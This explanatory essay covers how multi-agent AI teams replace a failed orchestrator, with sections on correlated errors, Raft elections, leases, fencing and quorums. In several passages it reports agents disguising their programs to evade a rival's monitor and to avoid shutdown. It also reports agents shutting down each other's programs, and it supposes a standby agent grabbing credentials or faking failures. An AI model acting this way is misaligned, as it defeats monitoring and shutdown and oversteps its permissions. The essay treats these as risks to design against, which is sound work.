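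Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found behaviour close to this. Agents in groups of four had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, aiming for a third of the group to do so. When all four saw the same random identification code, 91% of the groups running on GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, about 20% of groups would have been. The agents mostly chose as if they were reading the code as a number and taking part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

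Giving each agent its own random code largely solved the problem. But some common codes begin with the time they were created, and when all four codes came from the same millisecond, they all counted as low numbers and more than 90% of the agents took part. An orchestrator that starts five subagents at the same moment could easily give them codes like these. Without any code, the Gemini agents never took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. Among groups with a shared code, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18% and 40%.

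Giving copies different titles doesn't necessarily make them act differently either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents collect coloured balls without communicating. If both agents chose the same ball, neither got anything. With randomness switched off, no pair finished the task, even when one agent was the "Leader" and the other the "Follower". After each collision, both changed their choice in the same way. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped somewhat, but an agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. When the two had to choose different balls, only about 30% of the predictions were right.

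A better method was to have each agent work out how to divide the whole task and then take the share that went with its role. Across all the tests of this kind, pairs using this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for pairs that relied on prediction. This may help explain why naming a chief executive changed so little in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

Stronger models may have less trouble taking different roles. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well, while several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result. The open-weight models did worse in games with four to six agents, but the researchers didn't test the two commercial models in those games because of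 the cost.

The five subagents in the migration would not behave identically even if they ran on one model. A has spent the night moving accounts and E has been writing instructions, so they have different information. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more for this reason. The risk of identical choices is probably greatest when the agents have just started or are all reacting to the same alert.

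### Would a copy make a good replacement?

A king's heir doesn't inherit his illness, but a copy of the orchestrator that takes over the same plan and records may fail at the same step. Reid and colleagues call such joint failures monoculture collapse. An input that causes an error in one agent can cause the same error in every agent built on the same model, and their agreement makes the wrong result look reliable.

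*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much agents' forecasting errors overlap. Between copies of one model, the correlation was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If *N* forecasters have an error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth this many independent forecasters:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and five are equivalent to about 1.3. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten agents that each use a different model are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

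Mixing models helps, but less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

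These figures need to be compared with a baseline. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, and more often if one wrong answer were especially plausible. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) found that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst makes different assumptions about what independent models would do. Forecasting errors are also of little use for predicting the effects of some crashes. If the orchestrator stopped because its machine lost power, a copy on another machine could take over without trouble.

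### Is this politics or engineering?

Some computer scientists see the matter as an ordinary problem of fault tolerance. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes two Claude agents that each created a database migration numbered 267, so that one silently overwrote the other. The agents were not rivals, and engineers have worked on such lost updates since the 1970s. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that agents in a team resemble computers in a network because they see only part of the situation, work at the same time, communicate through messages and sometimes fail.

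kirancodes, in *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, argues that smarter models can't escape these difficulties. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the participants are. kirancodes also treats an agent that misreads its instructions as a Byzantine fault. On this view, two agents that keep reversing each other's decisions are failing to reach agreement, and nothing is gained by calling it a feud.

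The case for a political view is that agents with goals can look for ways around an obstacle. Halpern (2008) observes in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that research on distributed computing has concentrated on faults, and game theory on strategy. A component with a crash fault follows the rules until it stops, so someone who had planned only for crashes would not have expected what one Opus 4.6 agent planned in the backend experiment. The agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

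Byzantine faults include every kind of misbehaviour, so a system that tolerates them also tolerates scheming agents, as long as the number of faulty members stays below a limit. If copies share an instruction that makes cheating useful, they may all cheat at once and exceed that limit. To foresee this, the designers have to ask what each agent could achieve by breaking the rules.

Several researchers have combined the two approaches. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) uses a model with Byzantine agents, altruistic agents that always follow the rules, and rational agents that break them when they benefit from doing so. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (2012) covers agents that might break the rules if doing so could benefit them in even one possible pattern of crashes.

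*The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (2019) examines an agent that poses as two agents to enter a leadership lottery twice. In a lottery among five agents, this would raise its chance of winning from one in five to two in six. A human claimant to a throne can't do this, but an agent that can start copies of itself might, so such a lottery needs a fixed list of entrants.

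These theories assume that agents are rational and pursue a definite payoff. A language model follows its instructions and the habits it learned in training, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

### What each view predicts at 2:20 a.m.

If the migration is purely a fault-tolerance problem, the five subagents will interfere with each other by accident. A may overwrite a record that B has just repaired, or all five may wait for a message that never comes. Locks, version numbers and a clear rule for what to do when no message arrives should prevent most of this. A deadline in A's instructions should make little difference.

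If the agents behave strategically, A's deadline should make it more likely to claim authority than E, whose work can wait until morning. A lock on the table might not stop A, which could tell B that the principal wants the table unlocked, or look for the orchestrator's credentials. There should be more trouble when the agents' instructions are harder to reconcile, even if the software is identical.

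The company could test these predictions by crashing the orchestrator repeatedly in a copy of the system. In half the runs, A and B would have compatible instructions. In the other half, A would have to finish by 6 a.m., while B would have to stop any unrepaired record from moving. A large difference between the two halves in how often they fought would favour the political view.

The evidence gives some support to both. A software fault as mundane as Meiklejohn's overwritten migration put several Mythos 5 agents in the same directory, but the agents then disguised their programs to avoid a shutdown. Better separation would have prevented the episode, though a theory of crashes would not have predicted the disguises. It makes sense to solve the engineering problem first, and then ask how an agent with a reason to get around the solution might do it.

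### Which political findings carry over?

The percentages for monarchs and autocrats are not evidence of the risk in software, but the reasoning behind them can still be useful where subagents meet the conditions it depends on.

| Finding about rulers | Does it transfer? | What it means for subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters may fight if they don't know whom the others will back. | Yes | Without a rule, each subagent has to guess whom the others will follow. |
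| Naming a successor who has no power base is ineffective. | Yes | A title achieves little without the plan, the credentials and a clear division of work. |
| Control of armed force helps to decide who takes over. | With changes | Credentials replace soldiers. One agent can use them alone, but the company can also withhold them. |
| Plotters win support by announcing that they have already won. | With changes | A message that every agent can read may settle who leads, even if it is false. |
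| A named successor may remove the ruler early. | With changes | A standby may gain the means, but it has a motive only if its instructions or training provide one. |
| A vacancy raises the risk of conflict. | With changes | The danger lasts until the principal responds, and the principal may be able to restart the orchestrator. |
| People wait if they expect to rule later. | No | An agent whose work ends with the task has no later turn to wait for. |
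| Harsh punishment deters plotters. | No | An agent may have nothing to lose, so limits on its permissions are more useful. |
| A much younger heir can afford to be patient. | No | Agents don't age. |

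## Who should take over, and how is the old orchestrator kept out?

For most teams, the safest arrangement is probably to prepare a standby in advance, have a simple program determine when it takes over, and have the database reject orders from the old orchestrator afterwards. The last step is easy to overlook, but without it a team with a clear line of succession can still have two leaders, because an orchestrator that froze or lost its connection may not have received notice that it was replaced and can keep giving orders.

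### Five ways to replace an orchestrator

The fallback authority is whoever is allowed to direct the subagents after the orchestrator fails. In the database migration, the company could give this role to a named standby, the first working agent on an ordered list, the winner of an election, a simple supervising program, or a person.

| Fallback authority | Speed | What it needs to know | How it can fail | Effect on succession problems |
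|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named standby | Seconds | The current plan and the record of work | It has the same fault as the orchestrator, or an outdated plan | Solves the coordination problem but creates a crown prince |
| Ordered list | Seconds, plus a further wait for each candidate that has also failed | The same, for every candidate | Agents disagree about which candidates are still running | Solves the coordination problem even after several failures, but creates several heirs |
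| Election | Under a second among servers, longer if language models deliberate | Who the members are and how to reach them | No candidate wins a majority | Needs no heir, but candidates may compete for votes |
| Supervising program | Seconds | Heartbeats, leases and a fixed rule | It crashes, or misses a bad plan | Has no motive to seize power, but can't do the orchestrator's planning |
| Human | Minutes to hours | A readable account of the work | Nobody is awake, or the person approves without understanding | Can settle any dispute with the principal's authority |

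Only the speed of elections among servers comes from measurements. The other speeds are rough estimates.

A company can combine these forms. A supervising program can count missed heartbeats and activate a standby to decide whether A should finish or undo its half-copied batch, which the program can't decide itself. A person would be too slow to keep the migration moving at 2:20 a.m., but may be the only one who knows whether the principal has approved the final switch.

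*Multi-agent orchestration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends an ordered list of replacements for every critical agent, with a note of how much each one would reduce quality. Regular health checks can activate the next agent without waiting for a timeout, and conflicts that the software can't settle go to a person. The guide warns that companies often write such lists but never test them, so they discover the gaps during a real failure.

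### How servers elect a leader

A supervising program can crash too. Engineers therefore often run several copies of it on different servers and let the copies elect a leader. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, introduced a method for this called Raft. A typical Raft group has five servers, one of which is the leader, and it keeps working as long as any three can communicate. Every server stores the number of the current epoch, which Raft calls a term. An election works as follows:

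1. The leader regularly sends heartbeats to the other servers.
2. Each of the others runs a timer of random length, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and restarts it whenever a heartbeat arrives.
3. If a server's timer runs out, the server becomes a candidate. It raises the epoch by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
4. Each server votes only once per epoch, for the first candidate that asks, but it refuses any candidate whose records are less up to date than its own.
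5. A candidate with votes from a majority of all five servers becomes leader and immediately sends heartbeats.
6. If nobody wins, each candidate waits for a new random time and tries again in a new epoch.

Two leaders can't win the same epoch, because any two majorities share at least one server and no server votes twice in an epoch. A leader steps down when it receives a higher epoch number, and servers reject requests whose epoch is lower than their own.

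Suppose the leader of epoch 7 crashes and the other four servers' timers are set to 160, 210, 250 and 290 milliseconds. The first server starts epoch 8 and has 50 milliseconds to collect two more votes before the next timer runs out. That is usually enough, since a round of messages takes about 15 milliseconds in a group like the one Ongaro and Ousterhout tested. If all four timers were set to 200 milliseconds, the servers would become candidates at once and vote for themselves. None would get the three votes they need, and the same thing could happen again 200 milliseconds later.

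Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a group of five and measured how long the group took to elect a new one. With identical timers, elections consistently took more than 10 seconds. With only 5 milliseconds of randomness in the timers, the group was typically without a leader for 287 milliseconds. With 50 milliseconds of randomness, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. They made the test deliberately hard by having the leader send a heartbeat to everyone just before it crashed, which started all the timers together.

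Subagents that are copies of one model would have the same difficulty if each tried to take charge after the orchestrator had been silent for a fixed time. Random delays solve this, but ordinary software should generate them because, judging by Ezaki and colleagues' results, five copies told to "wait a random time" might all wait about equally long. A random number generator would also fail if all five copies started it from the same number.

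Ongaro and Ousterhout first planned to rank the servers, so that a candidate would give way to any higher-ranked rival. But if the higher-ranked server then failed, the lower-ranked one had to stand again, and doing so too early could disrupt an election that was about to succeed. Each fix created new problems, so they chose random delays instead. A ranked list is probably safer if one program works through it than if the candidates apply it to each other.

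### Should the subagents themselves vote?

Raft works because every server follows the voting rule exactly, which language models may not do. In the election games, agents traded favours for votes, and in the experiment by Del Giudice and colleagues, they split into factions. One test in *AgentsNet* (2025) has language-model agents elect a leader. After the agents exchange messages, the researchers ask each one whether it is the leader, and the team passes only if exactly one says yes. A company avoids the risk of ending up with no leader or several if small programs hold the election and the subagents only learn the result.

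The heartbeats should come from a program as well. Raft's timeouts have to be much longer than a round of messages, and a language model may take minutes on a hard step. If the model had to send the heartbeats, the team would need to wait several minutes before replacing it. The program that runs the model can send one every second, but those heartbeats continue even if the model has stalled. The system in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) therefore uses heartbeats to detect crashed agents and a time limit on each answer to detect stalled ones.

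Neither check would catch an orchestrator that sends contradictory orders on time. Raft is designed for servers that fail by stopping, so it would not replace such a leader. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), existing systems for Byzantine faults usually let the agents judge the leader's proposal and start a new round under another leader if the first is faulty. This adds a round for each faulty leader.

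### What happens when the old orchestrator wakes up

Electing a new leader does not stop the old one from sending orders to the database. Suppose a small program, the lease service, gives the orchestrator the right to act for 30 seconds at a time under epoch 7. The orchestrator renews its lease at 2:20:00 a.m. and then decides to let B lock the accounts table for repairs, but its machine freezes for 45 seconds before it can send the order.

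| Time | Event | Database without fencing | Database with fencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:20:00 | The orchestrator renews its lease and freezes. | No new order | The highest epoch on record is 7. |
| 2:20:30 | The lease expires. | No new order | No new order |
| 2:20:32 | The lease service gives the standby a lease under epoch 8. | No new order | No new order |
| 2:20:34 | The standby reserves the table for A, which has a batch to finish. | Accepts the order | Accepts the order and records epoch 8 |
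| 2:20:45 | The old orchestrator resumes and sends its order to give the table to B, marked epoch 7. | Accepts the order, so A loses the table in the middle of its batch | Refuses the order, because 7 is lower than 8 |

Without fencing, the team now has a split brain. The standby has told A to continue, but A's changes fail. B repairs records that A has already copied, so the new system keeps the faulty versions. The old orchestrator is following its plan correctly and has no sign that 45 seconds are missing. With fencing, the late order has no effect, and the old orchestrator can discover that it is no longer in charge when it next tries to renew its lease.

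Even if the orchestrator checks its lease before each order and stops when the lease has expired, an order can still reach the database too late, as Kleppmann (2016) explains in an article on distributed locks. The machine can freeze after the check but before it sends the order. The network can also delay the order, as in an incident at GitHub where messages were held up for about 90 seconds. HBase, a widely used database, once had a bug of this kind, and etcd, a service that stores coordination data, comes with a small demonstration that reproduces the problem.

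Fencing also resolves the dilemma A faced when the orchestrator stopped responding. If the orchestrator was only slow, the team has replaced it unnecessarily and lost perhaps half a minute, but the old and new orchestrators can't overwrite each other's orders. The company can then choose the lease length for convenience. A shorter lease brings the standby in sooner but replaces more orchestrators that were only slow.

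### Gaps that fencing leaves

The check has to happen in the system the company wants to protect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a check in the scheduler, the program that hands out work, is too early, because the scheduler may have approved the order before the old leader froze. If the database can't compare epochs, the company can put a small program in front of it to compare them, and give only that program a working password.

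In the example, the standby receives epoch 8 at 2:20:32, but the database does not receive it until 2:20:34. If the old orchestrator had resumed at 2:20:33, the database would still have accepted its order. The standby should therefore register the new epoch with every system that the team can change before it reads the state of the work and makes plans.

Subagents are still carrying out the old orchestrator's assignments when the standby takes over. If A marks its changes with the epoch of its assignment, the database will reject them once it has recorded epoch 8. A must then wait until the standby confirms the batch. This delays A, but it stops A from continuing work that the standby has given to another subagent.

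Fencing can't undo an action that has already taken effect, or show whether one has. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents that may make one payment each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the confirmation gets lost, so a supervising program assumes that the first agent has stopped running and returns its share to the common budget. The second agent spends that share as well, and then the first agent's payment goes through, so the team has made three payments when it was allowed only two.

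Zhu and Wang treat an uncertain payment as spent until the system receiving it confirms what happened. The standby should treat the migration the same way. If the old orchestrator may have started the final switch to the new system, the standby has to check the website's settings before it starts or cancels anything.

The record of epochs must also survive the failure of the agents it governs. Jarmak argues that a modest team can keep it in a single reliable database, without a group of servers that vote. Adding servers doesn't necessarily make a lease safer. Kleppmann criticises Redlock, a method that grants a lease when a majority of servers agree, because it relies on their clocks. If one program holds a lease from three of five servers and the clock on one of the three jumps forward, that server may expire the lease early and grant it to a second program, which can then also collect a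 majority. Redlock's creator disputed the criticism, but Kleppmann maintained it, partly because Redlock doesn't produce the rising numbers that fencing needs.

A current epoch doesn't make an order sensible. As Jarmak notes, it only entitles the order to the usual checks.

### What should the standby know, and what should it be able to do?

The knowledge that prepares a standby agent to take over can also help it remove the current orchestrator. A company can limit this risk by giving the standby the whole plan but no working password.

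The replacement orchestrator needs the plan, the record of finished work, the current assignments, the principal's approvals and a list of every action that has affected other systems. Subagents don't pick all this up while working. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that in every agent framework it examined, the orchestrator passes on a changed document by putting the new version into the next prompt of each agent that might need it. When the orchestrator fails, each agent is left with whatever its last prompt contained.

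*S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that stores a team's shared data on several servers using Raft. At first, the data was copied to every server, but only the leader kept the record of which version each agent had read. A new leader therefore couldn't tell when an agent was about to make a change based on an outdated version. To fix this, the designers copied that record to all the servers too.

The list of past actions matters because a restarted agent can repeat them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that store information over long periods, explains that an agent restored from a saved state tends to word its requests slightly differently the second time. Other systems then treat them as new and may carry out an irreversible action twice. If each action has a fixed identifier that the standby inherits, those systems can recognise a repeat.

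Until the handover, the standby should be able to read all this but not give orders or change data. Raft similarly sends new servers the group's records but doesn't count their votes until they have caught up. The standby's credentials should become active only when the lease service gives it a new epoch, and should expire with its lease. *Always-On Agents* warns about access keys that remain valid after the consent behind them has ended. A standby that kept the orchestrator's passwords after the migration would create this problem.

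Even after the handover, the standby doesn't need all of the orchestrator's permissions. To finish the migration, it has to be able to assign work, pause subagents and reserve tables, but not disable accounts, change passwords or start copies of itself. It should also need the principal's approval for the final switch, since taking over the orchestrator's role doesn't include that approval.

A standby with no active credentials before the handover has almost no chance of taking over early, so in Zhou's model it has little reason to try.

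### Who may declare that the orchestrator has failed?

The standby shouldn't decide alone whether to take over. Even without any ambition to be in charge, a standby told to finish the migration by 6 a.m. may be too quick to interpret a delay as a failure.

In Raft, a candidate can call an election but can't decide the result alone. Other servers ignore its request for votes if they have heard from the leader within the minimum election timeout. Ongaro and Ousterhout added this rule because servers that had been removed from a group stopped receiving heartbeats, called elections and forced working leaders to step down. The same rule would keep a standby orchestrator from taking over while other agents are still hearing from the current one.

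*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) is a system that forms teams from a large pool of agents. When an agent gets no answer from another, it asks several others to try, and the system reports the silent agent as dead only if they all fail. This avoids mistaking a single broken connection for a dead agent, but it doesn't help if the whole team has lost contact with a working orchestrator.

In *LeaseGuard* (2026), a fixed program stands between the agents and the systems they want to change. If an agent's request would destroy the work of another agent that holds a lease, the program checks the lease holder's health itself and ignores any rival's claim that the holder has failed. The lease holder loses its protection only if it is unhealthy or the request comes with a valid override.

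Such checks give a rival a reason to make the orchestrator look unhealthy. A standby that could stop the orchestrator's program or flood it with requests could make it miss heartbeats, which other agents would then truthfully report. Agents in the backend experiment repeatedly shut down each other's programs, so this is a realistic concern. The standby should therefore have no access to the orchestrator's machine or to the lease service's settings.

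With a lease, nobody has to declare a failure. The orchestrator loses its right to act if it doesn't renew in time, and the standby can only report a suspicion. For further protection, the company could keep three candidates equally well informed and have the lease service choose one at random at the handover, much as Mexican presidents kept several ministers in the running. None could then count on benefiting from the orchestrator's removal. But the company would have to keep three copies of the plan up to date, which is probably not worth it if the candidates lack the means to interfere.

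An old orchestrator that recovers shouldn't automatically get its role back. In PANDA, an agent that learns it has been wrongly reported dead announces itself again, which cancels the report. That works for ordinary members, but if the agent was an orchestrator and another agent has already taken over its role, the team needs epochs to decide which of them is in charge. In Raft, the returning leader becomes a follower.

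### What current agent systems do

Few of the systems described here have a complete procedure for replacing an orchestrator. Shaikh and colleagues describe agent frameworks as having the same reliability features as ordinary software: retries after errors, step limits, and timeouts. These can repeat or end a failed step, but they don't provide a way to choose a new orchestrator.

Anthropic's agent teams for Claude Code keep one lead throughout. According to Anthropic's manual, the user can talk to any member directly, and members can message each other. According to the notes in *agent teams*, members take work from a shared task list, with locks to prevent two of them from claiming the same task. If the lead failed while the other members were still running, the user could direct them.

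Anthropic relies on restarts instead of succession for its hosted agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its requests, often runs in the same isolated environment as the agent's files and close to its credentials. If that environment fails, the whole run ends. In the hosted service, the harness runs separately and the session log is stored outside it, so Anthropic can say that "nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash". A restart needs no successor, so it avoids the crown-prince problem. It can still produce two leaders if the old harness was only frozen, so it needs fencing too.

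*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a more elaborate supervisor, a separate layer of software that watches the agent's work, estimates what kind of failure has occurred, chooses a remedy within a fixed budget and checks whether the work can safely continue. This supervisor can respond to more kinds of failure than a program that only counts heartbeats, but it can also misjudge the cause.

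PANDA comes closer to a real succession. When a team has an orchestrator, the agent that first received the task can monitor it, and another agent can keep a copy of the plan so that a replacement doesn't have to start again. In PANDA's chain arrangement, agents pass the work along without an orchestrator. Each reissued task carries a higher number, so the system can end duplicate chains when it detects them. In a test with Wikipedia questions, Laws and Nita-Rotaru crashed at least one agent during every task. PANDA completed all the tasks, while Magentic-One and two other systems completed none. These results cover crashed agents in general, so they don't show how well a replacement orchestrator performs.

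*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, April 2026) gives the clearest rules for a missing leader, in a protocol for agents that work for different people or organisations. A coordinator puts all changes to shared data in order, and heartbeats show which agents are still running. If the coordinator becomes unavailable, the agents may keep reading and planning but must not change anything shared. When the coordinator recovers, it rebuilds its records from a saved copy and a log, then raises the epoch number so that everyone rejects messages from before the failure. If an agent broke the rule and made changes in the meantime, the coordinator reports the mismatch, and someone with the authority to resolve it must do so.

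MPAC also has a procedure for when an ordinary agent disappears. The protocol suspends the agent's declared plans, and another agent can take them over once its request is approved. Qian and colleagues tried this with Claude agents in a simulated crash, and a surviving agent claimed the work.

There is no equivalent for the coordinator. MPAC's epochs can exclude messages from before a restart, but its two reference versions run only one coordinator at a time. Qian and colleagues have not tested whether the protocol detects two coordinators running at once, and leave a full handover to future work. They also assume that a faulty coordinator stops and doesn't send false messages. Under these rules, A would stop in the middle of its batch at 2:20 a.m., and the team would wait until the same coordinator came back. AWS's guide favours letting agents use a short outage to finish work they had already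 started, so A could complete the batch but not begin another.

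## How many agents should have to agree?

Three out of five agents are enough to choose a leader if all five follow the voting rules. If one of them may lie, four must agree. For an irreversible step such as the final switch to the new database, even agreement among all five may not be enough, because copies of one model often make the same mistake.

### Two groups of three always overlap

Suppose the company lets the five subagents replace their orchestrator by a vote, and each has one vote per epoch. Let *n* be the number of members, *q* the quorum, and *f* the number of members that may fail. Any two groups of *q* members have at least this many members in common:

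2*q* − *n*

If two groups of *q* are drawn from the same *n* members, at least 2*q* − *n* members must be in both. With five members and a quorum of three, the groups share at least one member, which is why Raft can't elect two leaders in the same epoch. With a quorum of two, A and B might elect one leader while C and D elect another.

The members that still work must also be able to form a quorum, so *q* can't be larger than *n* − *f*. With a quorum of three, two of the five can crash and the others can still decide. Adding a sixth member would not let the group survive a third crash, because a majority of six is four.

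If a network fault separates A, B and C from D and E, the group of three can elect a leader and the group of two can't. D and E have to wait, even if they are working perfectly. This only works if everyone counts votes out of five, including members that don't answer. If D and E counted only the members they could reach, they could elect their own leader with two votes out of two, and the team would have two leaders, a failure known as split brain.

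A crash can also hide the result of a vote. Suppose A and B vote for the final switch, D and E vote against it, and C crashes before the others receive its vote. The other four see a tie and can't tell which way C voted. Lecture slides from Stanford call this a stuck state. In a leadership election, the members can vote again in a new epoch, as Raft's servers do. But before voting again on the final switch, the others must check, as a standby would, whether C counted three votes in favour and started the switch before it crashed.

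### What changes if one member lies

A Byzantine member can vote twice. C could tell A and B that it supports A, and tell D and E that it supports D. Each candidate would then count three votes, and both would take charge. To prevent this, the overlap between any two quorums must include at least one honest member, so it has to be larger than the number of liars:

2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1

With five members and one possible liar, 2*q* must be at least 7, so the quorum is four. C's double vote now elects neither candidate, because each has only three votes.

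| Quorum out of five | Smallest overlap | Liars the group can have without electing two leaders | Silent members the group can have and still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A liar can also refuse to vote, so the group is fully protected only against the smaller of the last two numbers. A quorum of four protects five subagents against one Byzantine member, but no quorum protects them against two. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to protect against *f* liars, which means four members for one liar and seven for two.

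The group gets stuck more often with the larger quorum. If a network failure splits the five subagents into groups of three and two, neither group has the four votes needed to elect a leader until the connection returns.

By this count, four members with a quorum of three could also cope with one liar. The fifth member becomes useful when the members store data, such as the orchestrator's plan, because an agent that reads the plan from a quorum has to recognise the latest version even if a liar sends a false one. Malkhi and Reiter show in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* that the overlap between two quorums must then contain at least 2*f* + 1 members, so that the honest ones outnumber the liars, and that this takes more than 4*f* members in total. Five members with a quorum of four just meet both conditions for one liar.

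### Why no rule can guarantee a decision

Overlapping quorums prevent two conflicting decisions, but they don't ensure that the group ever reaches a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic procedure can guarantee both agreement and an eventual decision if one member may crash, delays are unlimited and no member has a clock for measuring timeouts.

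The first part of the proof shows that the subagents' initial preferences can't always settle the outcome. Suppose they did, and the subagents had to choose between "switch" and "wait". Some sets of preferences would lead to "switch" and others to "wait". Changing one subagent's preference at a time would turn a set of the first kind into one of the second, so at some step a change in a single preference, say C's, would flip the outcome. But if C crashes before it sends anything, the other four receive the same messages in both cases and must make the same decision. This contradicts the assumption, so at least one set of preferences leaves the outcome open. The second part shows that whenever the outcome is open, some order of messages keeps it open, so unlucky delays could prevent a decision forever.

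Endless bad luck of this kind is unlikely, and Fischer and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out practical solutions. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, assumes instead that delays have a limit, even if nobody knows what it is. Trail of Bits' *Motivating global stabilization* (2021) explains another version, in which the limit is known but starts to apply only at some unknown time. When Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's paper won a prize in 2007, the citation by DISC (2007), a distributed computing conference, credited it with helping to show that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress whenever conditions are stable.

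Timeouts only determine when the subagents try again. A timeout that is too short causes an unnecessary election, but the overlap still prevents two winners. If the subagents lengthen the timeout after every failed attempt, it will eventually exceed the real delay, and an election can succeed.

The proof also leaves out the trivial procedure of giving the same answer every time. A company that names a standby in advance uses this procedure to decide who leads, so its agents only have to agree on when the standby takes over.

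### Language models often fail to finish a vote

These rules assume that honest members follow the procedure exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a stake in which number won. In each round, each agent proposed a number, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop.

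Even without malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. Most of the others ran out of time. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in only 33.3%. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention malicious agents, and in 59.1% when they warned that some might be present, although none were.

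A simple program can make up for much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents and added malicious ones. With two malicious agents, far fewer than a group of 17 should be able to handle, the honest agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. When a program discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the honest agents agreed every time. But the malicious agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the program removes, so it might not have stopped a malicious agent that proposed moderate numbers.

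Both studies used small open-weight models, so current commercial models would probably do better. Still, the results are another reason to run the elections with small programs.

### Why five copies can be worth one vote

A quorum can be right about who won and still make a bad decision. Suppose the five subagents vote on whether the new database is ready, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong at once:

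10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four agents out of five, respectively. The majority is therefore wrong 0.9% of the time, which makes voting look attractive.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a flaw that all five share. In 5% of cases, they are all wrong together. In the other 95%, each errs independently with a probability of 5.3%, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The majority is wrong in only 0.13% of those cases, but the shared errors remain:

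0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

The majority is now wrong 5.1% of the time, about six times as often as before. A larger quorum hardly helps, as the following figures for the same five agents show.

| Quorum out of five | Approves a bad switch, independent errors | Approves a bad switch, half of errors shared | Blocks a good switch, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
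| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 27.5% |

Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate bad approvals if the errors were independent, but with shared errors it leaves them at 5% and blocks more than a quarter of good approvals. Adding voters doesn't help either. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that probability is 5%.

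*Odds Law* (2026) also shows that a shared influence does less harm if it never makes the members less accurate than a coin toss. Adding voters then still improves the result, but more slowly.

Real models may share much more than half of their errors. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When one model judged the same case several times, the typical correlation between its errors was 1.00, so its second and third votes added almost nothing. Between models from different families, the correlation was still about 0.6.

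As in forecasting, mixing models helps only somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that they were worth about two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

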